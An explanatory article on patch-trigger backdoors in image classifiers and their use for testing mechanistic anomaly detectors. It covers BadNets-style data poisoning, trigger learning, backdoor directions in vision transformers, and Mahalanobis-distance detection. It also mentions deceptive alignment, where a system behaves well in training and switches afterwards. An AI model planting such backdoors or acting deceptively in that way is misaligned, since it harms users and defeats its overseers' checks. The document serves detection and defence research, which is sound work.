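# Patch-trigger backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detectors

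## What is a patch-trigger backdoor, and what is the detector asked to do?

A patch-trigger backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an image classifier give a label that an attacker chose when a small fixed pattern of pixels appears in a picture. On pictures without the pattern, the classifier works as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built such classifiers to show what can go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its network. AI safety researchers later began using them to test mechanistic anomaly detectors, programs that try to flag an output when a network produced it for unusual internal reasons.

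An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds offsets and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

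Here a_0 is the picture, and the numbers a_i are the activations of layer i. A training procedure adjusts the weights w and offsets b until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures, so whoever controls the examples and their labels has a good deal of control over what the network computes.

### The BadNets attack

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and gets the trained weights back. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures the network's accuracy on labelled pictures she has kept to herself and rejects the network if the accuracy is too low. An attacker in the trainer's position must therefore keep accuracy high on ordinary pictures while changing the network's answer on pictures that carry the trigger. He cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user has fixed the design,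 so the same set of weights must handle both kinds of picture.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy and gives each copy the label he wants. He adds the copies to the training set and trains almost as usual. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before the training error converged, which an attacker who runs the training is free to do.

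The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and a false label. Linux Magazine's *Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives an example using MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It alters 600 of the 60,000 training images, turning one pixel near the corner white and changing the label to 8, for a poisoning rate of 1%. Gu and colleagues instead added patched copies and kept the originals, so copying a tenth of 60,000 images would give 6,000 poisoned images out of 66,000, or about 9%.

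Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the finished network labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. It makes sense to leave images that already belong to the attacker's class out of the ASR, since any decent classifier would give them that label anyway.

Attackers also differ in the rule they plant. An all-to-one rule sends all triggered images to the same class, as in the Linux Magazine example, where they all become 8s. An all-to-all rule sends triggered images from each class to a different class. Gu and colleagues used an all-to-all rule that changes digit i to digit i + 1. They also used a narrower rule, neither all-to-one nor all-to-all, that affects only triggered images of one chosen digit and changes them to one other chosen digit.

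Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers (layers that slide the same small filters across the picture) and two fully connected ones. The network reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. As triggers, they used either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no unmodified digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

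Gu and colleagues tried the narrow rule with the single pixel on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and for some pairs it was slightly below. The attack failed most often when ones were relabelled as fives, and even then the network failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.09% of triggered images. The all-to-all rule is more demanding, because the network still has to recognize the digit before it can give the wrong answer. It worked nearly as well, with an average clean error of 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. A user who tests only on clean images has no way to notice the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also varied the proportion of poisoned images in the training set. As it rose, the network made more errors on clean images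 and the attack failed less often, but the attack still succeeded when only 10% of the training set was poisoned.

The second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs taken from a car. A larger network first found the sign in the picture, then classified it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The attack aimed to make the network classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The table gives Gu and colleagues' reported accuracy on clean images and, in the last row, the attack success rate, all in per cent.

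| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, clean | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs, clean | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs, clean | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with trigger, labelled speed limit | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, even though the averages look harmless. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected that network. The attack also succeeds less often on traffic signs than on MNIST. The signs appear at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues could scale the sticker to the sign, but they had no data on the sign's angle, so they could not tilt the sticker to match.

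In a variant with the yellow square, the attack aimed to make the network give every triggered sign a random wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor scored 82% on the same pictures, compared with 90% on clean ones, so the sticker slightly reduces accuracy on its own. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack outside the dataset by photographing a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object captured by a camera.

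The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads the backdoored American network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network derived in the same way from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived, but in a weak form. Gu and colleagues strengthened it by returning to the American network and multiplying the input weights of the neurons that responded only to the trigger. With a factor of 20, accuracy on Swedish signs fell to 45.1% for triggered pictures and 68.3% for clean ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

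### Why alignment researchers took up backdoors

Gu and colleagues wrote for people who buy or download models. Interest in backdoors from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, goes back to a 2022 proposal by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works mostly on theory. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information that it uses internally.) The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the model only predicts pictures. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, or tampers with the cameras, the correct prediction is still a picture of a diamond, so the owner can't tell from the output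 whether the diamond is safe.

ARC proposed looking at how the model arrives at its prediction. The first step is to explain how the model's weights lead it to predict a diamond in a set of cases where the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. This explanation is the normal reason. The second step is to check whether the normal reason also accounts for the prediction in a new case. For example, the normal reason might depend on a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief has swapped the diamond, that explanation no longer applies, even if the picture looks perfect.

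ARC also stated the problem more generally. Let f be a model together with some numerical property of its output, and let D be a set of normal inputs on which f varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] is due to the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much is due to new ones. Ordinary outlier detection looks for odd inputs, but a mechanistic anomaly is an input that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal. A bizarre picture does not count if the model processes it as usual. The detector can use any method that finds mechanistic anomalies, mechanistic or not.

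Beyond the vault, ARC mainly had deceptive alignment in mind as an application. This is the possibility that a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal, and stops once training ends. If good and bad behaviour come from different internal processes, a detector might catch the switch when it happens.

Testing a mechanistic anomaly detector is hard because it requires a model with an anomalous mechanism and a reliable record of when that mechanism is active. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Researchers can, however, plant a backdoor. They then know which test images carry the trigger, and a high attack success rate is good evidence that the backdoor decides the label on those images. ARC had listed backdoors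 first among its suggested experiments for similar reasons. A backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, it is easy to tell whether a method works, and even very small networks can hold a backdoor. ARC also warned that a backdoor is far more artificial than the distinction between a real diamond and a doctored camera feed.

### The detection task

ARC's version leaves open what counts as a reason or an explanation, and no definition has won general acceptance since. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, proposed to go ahead without one and to build test cases on which most people would agree. A task in their sense has three parts:

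- a model, usually a neural network;
- a source of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a source of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous, which the detector has to sort.

The detector gets the model and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. It may also get untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which ones are anomalous. With those labels, the task would become ordinary supervised learning, in which a second classifier is trained on both normal and anomalous examples. Keenan and colleagues define the task in nearly the same way, but also assume that the defender knows nothing about the model's training method or data.

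Labels are restricted because the detector is meant to catch failures that nobody has seen yet. Most work on backdoors makes stronger assumptions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that work on backdoors in language models usually assumes that a rare word or pattern in the input causes the bad behaviour. An anomaly detector is supposed to work without that assumption, even when it is correct, as it is for patch triggers.

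The smallest complete example comes from *cupbearer*, a Python library for building such tasks and comparing detectors on them. The documentation for its first packaged version uses a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST. The trigger is a white pixel in the top left corner, and the rule is all-to-one, meaning that every digit with the trigger is labeled as a zero. The user trains the network on poisoned data, then fits a detector to it using only clean images. The detector measures how far the network's activations on a new image lie from its activations on clean ones. Finally, the user runs the detector on a mixture of clean and triggered images.

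This network answers "zero" both for a handwritten zero and for a seven with a white pixel in its corner. The detector should pass the first image and flag the second, even though the outputs are the same. It is less clear what the detector should do with a handwritten zero that has the white pixel, because "zero" is the correct label and either the digit's shape or the pixel would produce it.

As a control, the same documentation suggests running the finished detector on images with an alteration that was never a trigger for this network, such as random noise. Noise makes an image unusual but does not set off the backdoor, so a detector that responds to mechanisms should not flag noisy digits.

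Detectors usually return a score for each image, higher for more anomalous, and researchers summarize the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three clean images score 1, 2 and 5, and two images with the trigger score 4 and 9. There are six ways to pair a triggered image with a clean one, and the triggered image scores higher in all of them except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and one that scored every triggered image above every clean one would get 1. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so the detector's user still has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Any threshold in this example produces at least one error. A threshold of 3 catches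 both triggered images but also flags a clean one, while a threshold of 6 flags no clean images but misses a triggered one.

The difficulty of the task depends partly on when the detector has to answer. EleutherAI's *mad research update* distinguishes online from offline detection. In online detection, the detector learns from the trusted set alone and judges each new input as it arrives, which is necessary for stopping a bad action before it takes effect. In offline detection, it receives a whole batch of inputs labeled as untrusted and can look for structure in the batch before judging any of them. For example, if a tenth of the images in the batch carry the same trigger, they may form a visible cluster that could not be detected from any single image.

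EleutherAI's experiments fit this expectation. On language models trained to answer questions in two different ways, the best online method had an average AUROC of 0.87 and the best offline method 0.94. The offline advantage should shrink when there are many kinds of anomalies, because each anomaly may be the only one of its kind in the batch. A patch trigger is the opposite extreme, because every anomaly contains the same pattern and presumably involves the same mechanism.

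### Judging an input or scanning a model

In both settings, the detector classifies inputs. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, instead had to determine whether a given model contained a backdoor, without seeing a triggered input. ARC expected classifying inputs to be "radically easier" than this.

Theoretical work supports this expectation. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) distinguishes static detection, which scans a model, from dynamic detection, which judges an input at run time. It draws on a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no feasible computation can find, even if the defender can read all the weights. This result rules out static detection in the worst case, but it leaves dynamic detection open because the defender then has an input that may be activating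 the backdoor.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned dynamic detection into a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1. Chance then picks the trigger x* from D. Now the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but almost never elsewhere:

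P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which. The defender has a chance because the trigger x* is chosen at random. If the attacker could pick x* himself, he could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs and call either one the original, so the defender would have no basis for deciding which was backdoored.

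With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every round if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of available functions is. For neural networks, d is on the order of the number of parameters. Real defenders have limited time, and under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit of moderate size so well that any efficient defender does hardly better than a coin toss.

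A patch trigger differs from the trigger in this game in two ways, one that helps the attacker and one that helps the detector. The attacker designs the patch, which the game's rules forbid because it would make him too strong. But a digit with a lit corner pixel stands out, because the corners of normal MNIST digits are dark, while the game's trigger comes from the same distribution as normal inputs and so looks like one of them.

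## What does a network learn from patched training images?

A patch trigger is easy to learn because it never varies. The cats in a training set differ in size, colour and pose, and some look like small dogs. The patch has the same pixels in the same place in every poisoned image, and under an all-to-one rule every training image that contains it has the same label. A network can therefore reduce its error on all the poisoned images by learning one simple association between a corner of the picture and that label.

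### From the patch to the wrong label

A 3 × 3 checkerboard patch with white corners has five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). A filter in the first convolutional layer takes a weighted sum of the nine pixels under it, adds an offset and applies φ, which here turns negative numbers into zero. If the weights are +1 for the white pixels and −1 for the black ones, and the offset is −4, the filter outputs 5 − 4 = 1 on the patch. If any one pixel changes colour, the output drops to 0. On a plain white wall, the sum plus the offset is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which φ turns into 0. Filters in real networks have less regular weights, but training only has to produce one whose output is clearly higher on the patch than on ordinary image content.

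Because the filter slides across the picture, it would give the same output for a patch in the middle. Later layers can make the position matter. Fully connected layers, for instance, have a separate weight for each position. *PASTA* (2026) tested ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs and found that a patch planted in the top left corner during training worked at test time only near that corner. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that position mattered less on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Random left-right flips, often used to add variety during training, could produce that result, although the effect disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred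 classes.

The later layers condense the picture into a list of numbers h, and the final layer gives each class k a score:

z_k = v_k · h + c_k

The class with the highest score becomes the answer. Suppose a picture of a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and the patch raises one of the numbers in h from 0 to 4. If the weight from that number is 2.5 for "speed limit" and −0.5 for "stop", the scores become 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for "stop". The network still computes the evidence for a stop sign, but the patch outweighs it. (An all-to-all rule needs something more elaborate, because the right shift then depends on the object.)

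Training produces such weights because it reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the training label. Let h_j be the number that is large when the patch is present, and t the attacker's class. For a poisoned image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from h_j to t is (p_t − 1)h_j. This is negative while p_t is below 1, and training moves weights against the gradient, so every poisoned image increases the weight. Clean images have h_j near 0 and hardly affect it. The weight from a number that responds to fur to the class "cat" doesn't grow as steadily, because pictures of cats raise it and pictures of dogs lower it. The patch's weight keeps growing until the patch outweighs even the clearest stop sign among the poisoned images, because that image's loss stays high until then.

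Measurements in *BackdoorBench* fit this account. Poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones, and for much of training those gradients had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The network rarely forgot a poisoned image once it had learned it.

### The loss on poisoned images falls first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small convolutional network on each poisoned set, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six of the attacks, including BadNets, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the clean loss fell steadily.

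The loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks. With BadNets, it also fell faster when Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% and then 10%. Even at 1%, or 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, the attack success rate was 99.5%.

*BackdoorBench* confirms the pattern in most cases with a different network, but not for BadNets. The loss on BadNets' poisoned training images did not fall below the loss on clean ones, even though the attack success rate on test images was far above the clean accuracy. The suggested explanation is that random cropping during training sometimes cut off the small patch. The cropped image keeps its false label, but the network has no patch to learn that label from, so the loss stays high. Li and colleagues trained their backdoored networks without cropping or similar changes, which is consistent with this explanation, but neither work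 tested it directly.

Individual poisoned images aren't easy to pick out by their loss, even though it falls faster on average. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on a set of German traffic signs. By then, many clean images also have a low loss, and some poisoned ones still have a high loss.

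Li and colleagues then changed the training procedure so that it pushed an image's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5. Clean images stayed near that level, while poisoned ones, whose loss drops much faster, still fell below it. On all three datasets, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned. Training the network against the labels of these images reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 3% without lowering clean accuracy. A mechanistic anomaly detector can't use this method because it is given the finished network. The training curves are still relevant to it because they show how little the network has to learn to respond to the patch.

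### Where the network processes the trigger

Researchers disagree about which part of a network holds a backdoor. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) place it in the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations by their mean and spread. Their main evidence is that they could remove backdoors by changing only these layers' parameters. This shows that the layers can block the trigger's effect, but not that the backdoor is located there. Their explanation also can't hold for all networks, because attackers can plant backdoors in vision transformers, which normally have no batch normalization.

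In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for the trigger inside these networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, turns each square into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. Each block moves information between tokens and adds its results to them. One extra token, the class token, collects information from the whole picture, and the final layer computes the answer from this token.

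The models came from BackdoorBench's public collection. They had 12 blocks and divided each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The triggers included patches (BadNets and TrojanNN), a faint picture blended over the whole image, and stealthier changes such as WaNet's slight warping.

For each layer l, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images, x without the trigger and x_t with it, and averaged the difference in activations:

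r^l = mean of (x_t^l − x^l)

If this vector represents the trigger, adding it to the activations of a clean image should produce the attacker's label, and subtracting it from those of a triggered image should restore the correct one. They tried both, either on all tokens or on the class token alone. They also edited the weights with W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the vector from one selected layer, scaled to length 1. After this edit, no block can add anything to the tokens in the direction of r̂. The table gives averages in per cent for the 33 models whose attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90%.

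| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, original model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Clean images given the attacker's label, vector added to all tokens | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 |
| The same, vector added to class token only | 59.3 | 62.1 | 89.0 |
| Triggered images labelled correctly, vector subtracted from all tokens | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| ASR after weight edit | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
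| Triggered images labelled correctly after weight edit | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| Clean accuracy before and after weight edit | 95.4, 93.9 | 78.6, 78.0 | 70.7, 70.4 |

The weight edit brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except the blended picture on CIFAR-100. The backdoor therefore depends mostly on one direction. The CIFAR-100 averages exclude BadNets because its attack success rates before the edit, 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8% at the three poisoning rates, were below the cut-off. A transformer evidently doesn't always learn a patch as readily as the convolutional networks did. The edit still worked on these models. At a 5% poisoning rate, it reduced the attack success rate from 78.7% to zero and raised accuracy on triggered images from 18.7% to 80.7%, close to the 81.8% on clean ones.

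Karayalçin and colleagues also compared layers. For patch triggers, adding the vector to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token alone had no effect at first but became effective within two or three layers. In two other kinds of transformer that they trained on Tiny ImageNet, changing the summary of the whole image set off the BadNets backdoor only in the final few layers. The stealthier triggers reached the class token earlier, probably because they leave traces in every square of the image, whereas information about a patch has to move from one place to the class token.

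The late arrival at the class token is the more informative of these results. Adding the average difference to all tokens in the first layers is close to pasting the patch into the picture, so it would probably work wherever the network recognizes the patch. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which examines backdoors in robot control models, similarly found that attention in the shallow layers of a vision transformer looked much the same with and without the trigger, and that the trigger drew attention to itself mainly in the deeper layers. Both results come from transformers, and the order may differ in a convolutional network. The method of Karayalçin and colleagues also requires full knowledge of the trigger, so it can only describe a backdoor that is already known.

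### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

A network learns to use a patch because the patch helps predict the label, which is also why it learns to use whiskers. This is true whether or not an attacker added the patch. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

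Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to pictures of other things pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". The training pictures were fairly realistic and their labels were true, so it is hard to say what a defender should object to. Some triggers need no attacker during training. In ordinary ImageNet models, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

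A person would notice a checkerboard in the corner of a hundred photographs, but only because they know what photographs normally look like. That knowledge is an assumption about the data. Existing defences make other assumptions, for example that the trigger is small, or that poisoned and clean images separate in the network's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues show that each of these can fail in its own way, and propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set.

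To define strength, they treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as "has cat ears" or "has the patch". They train many networks on random parts of the training set. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training data contained exactly k images with it. (The margin is the score of the image's label minus the highest score of any other class, and for poisoned images the label is the attacker's.) The strength is the gain from one more example:

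s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Let p be the number of training images with the trigger, and α the fraction of the training set that each network receives. The assumption is that at k = αp the trigger is stronger, by at least some fixed δ > 0, than any other feature that occurs in p images.

The argument for it assumes that the attack succeeds. The network does badly on the attacker's label when trained without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, and does well when trained with all of them, so g(p) is high. The curve must therefore climb steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

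This reasoning places the steep part somewhere between 0 and p, but the assumption holds only if it is at αp. This difference mattered in Khaddaj and colleagues' own tests. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with small patterns, such as a black pixel or a 3 × 3 black square in the top left corner, and trained 100,000 networks per experiment on random halves of the data. They checked whether their estimate of the trigger's strength ranked the poisoned training images above the clean ones. In three of the four experiments with false labels, the AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.999, but it was only 0.609 in the fourth, which had a 5% poisoning rate.

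The margin in that experiment did not change with the number of poisoned images, so the measured strength was about zero. Each half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had presumably learned the rule from far fewer. When Khaddaj and colleagues gave each network only 30% of the data, or about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 0.993. A patch fits the assumption well if its strength is measured before the network has finished learning it. A very easy trigger can look weak by this definition because more examples do not increase the margin.

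These AUROC values come from a test of the assumption that uses knowledge of which images carry the trigger. The practical search, which lacks that knowledge, ranked poisoned images less well, with AUROCs from 0.744 to 0.943 in the same four experiments. That was still good enough for a defence, since attack success rates fell from 50–99% to 0.8–2.3% after Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images and retrained.

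A mechanistic anomaly detector uses its trusted set as the standard for what is normal, so a corner patch that never occurs there is anomalous by definition. But if the trusted set includes many cats in hats, the network's use of hats to identify cats is also normal, and there is no clear basis for flagging a dog in a hat that the network classifies as a cat.

### What a detector can use

A detector with a clean trusted set can look for several effects of the way a network learns a patch. The patch shifts the activations in much the same way each time, which is why Karayalçin and colleagues could move clean images into the attacker's class by adding one average vector. In *When Attention Betrays*, triggered inputs formed a compact cluster beside the clean ones, although the plot came from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data that can distort distances between groups. *Removing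 the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor region in activation space, and the trigger moves most clean inputs into it. Other changes to the image can reach the same region, so a detector that recognizes it might also catch triggers that the attacker never used in training.

The patch also overrides the rest of the picture. Zhou and colleagues use this to test a suspicious image. They cut out its most influential region and paste it onto clean images. If the network's labels for those images change, the region probably contains a trigger. A tennis ball could pass the same test in an ordinary ImageNet model, so passing does not prove that someone planted the region.

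Finally, the trigger relies on processing that clean images barely need. When Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction from the weights, average clean accuracy over the 33 models fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network had neurons that responded only to the trigger. *BackdoorBench* measured a sharp loss surface for BadNets, which conflicts with the claim that backdoors lie in flat directions of the loss. It suggests that a path of very high activation may cause the sharpness. If trusted images leave such a path almost unused, normal activity there will vary very little, and even a moderate response to the patch will stand out to the detector.

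## Why do detectors that read activations flag patched images?

A patch changes a network's activations in much the same way on every image, partly in directions where trusted images hardly vary. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses this regularity to correct wrong answers at run time by moving the activations back. A detector isn't given the direction of the change in advance, so it needs a distance measure that gives a lot of weight to changes that are rare among normal images and little weight to common ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which *cupbearer* uses in its MNIST example, does this.

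### The Mahalanobis distance

The user picks a layer and runs the network on the trusted images. Each image gives a vector h, with one number for each activation in the layer. From these vectors the detector computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries record how strongly two activations rise and fall together. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance:

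d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If the activations are uncorrelated, the score is the sum of the squares of each activation's difference from its mean divided by its standard deviation. For example, on trusted images, a neuron that responds to fur might have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a neuron that responds to the patch might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a patched picture of a cat gives activations of 7 for the fur neuron and 1 for the patch neuron, the fur neuron adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score. The patch neuron adds (1/0.1)² = 100, although its activation differs from its mean by only half as much.

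The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ also accounts for correlations. If two neurons almost always fire together on trusted images, an image that activates only one of them gets a high score, even if each value is common on its own.

The user needs a threshold to turn the score into an alarm. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it so that a fixed share of trusted images, such as 5%, would set off the alarm, or adjusting it to the scores seen during use. The method takes little compute, since most detectors that read activations need only one pass through the network per image.

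### How far does the patch have to move the activations?

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Take a layer with 512 activations, as many as ResNet-18 has just before its final layer. Suppose that on clean images they vary independently and follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The score d² is then a sum of 512 squares. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so d² has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √1024 = 32.

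Now suppose the patch adds the same vector, of length s, to the activations of every image. The mean score rises to 512 + s² and the variance to 1024 + 4s². If both sets of scores are roughly normal, then

AUROC ≈ Φ( s² / √(2048 + 4s²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Length of shift s | Shift per activation if spread evenly (standard deviations) | Mean d² of triggered images | AUROC | Triggered images caught at 5% false alarms |
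|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.27 | 548 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.71 | 768 | 1.000 | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 1.41 | 1,536 | 1.000 | over 99.9% |

A shift of length 16 is enough for an almost perfect ranking, even if it moves each of the 512 activations by only 0.71 standard deviations. A change of that size would be hard to notice in a single neuron, but the changes add up across all 512.

Once the AUROC reaches 1.000, it also stops measuring how far apart the scores of clean and triggered images are. Between s = 16 and s = 32, the gap between the mean scores grows from 256 to 1,024, while the AUROC stays at 1.000. Halving the shift in activations from 32 to 16 therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged, but halving it again to 8 lowers the AUROC to 0.91. A published AUROC of 1.0 doesn't show how much weaker a trigger could be before the detector started to miss it.

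The Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive to a shift in any one direction because it covers all of them. If the direction of the shift were known, the detector could ignore the other 511. Along that direction, clean images would have a mean of 0 and triggered ones a mean of s, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the AUROC would be Φ(s/√2). Even a shift of 6 would then give an AUROC of 1.000 instead of 0.78.

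Real activations aren't normally distributed, and many are exactly zero on most images because φ sets negative numbers to zero. The lengths in the table don't apply to a real network, but the upper limit on the AUROC does.

### Class means and layers

A single mean for all trusted images is a crude summary of a classifier's later layers, where images form one group per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a separate mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix for the variation within classes. Their score is the distance to the closest class:

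d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for this choice. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the probability of each class given h has exactly the form that a network's final layer computes. This doesn't prove that real activations are normal. As a check, they classified images by the closest class mean and got about the same accuracy as with the network's final layer.

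A detector that measures distance from a single mean can miss patched images. Suppose the activations are one-dimensional and the clean images of two equally common classes lie around −10 and +10, with a variance of 1 within each class. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. If a patch moves an image from +10 to +4, its score falls from 100/101, or about 1, to 16/101, or about 0.16, so it looks more normal than a typical clean image. Measured from the closest class mean, its score is 6² = 36, far above the clean average of 1. A single mean works only if the patch also moves the activations in a direction that doesn't separate the classes, which a strong patch usually seems to do.

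Lee and colleagues also combined several layers by computing a score for each layer l and taking the weighted sum Σ_l α_l d_l². They chose the weights by training a small classifier on examples of normal and abnormal images. A mechanistic anomaly detector has no labelled anomalies, so its designer has to fix a rule in advance, such as equal weights. Rescaling each layer's scores before adding them then helps, because wider layers would otherwise dominate the sum. Under the assumptions of the worked example, clean scores have a standard deviation of 128 in a layer with 8,192 activations, four times that in a layer with 512.

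Lee and colleagues also changed each image slightly to reduce its distance to the closest class, which tends to bring normal images closer than abnormal ones. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers as the abnormal inputs, the basic score had an AUROC of 0.939. Changing the image raised it to 0.983, combining layers raised it to 0.984, and doing both raised it to 0.991. They tested the method on unfamiliar pictures and on images altered to fool the network, but not on backdoors. Researchers now use the same calculation, originally meant to find odd inputs, to look for odd mechanisms.

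### Too few images for a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 different entries, and a defender may have only a thousand trusted images from which to estimate them. The estimated variances along some directions are then far too small, and inverting the matrix turns these small numbers into large ones. If the activations were normally distributed, the 1,000 images used for the estimate would have an average score of about 512, which is the correct value, but new clean images would average about 1,050. A threshold based on the original images' scores would therefore flag nearly every new clean image.

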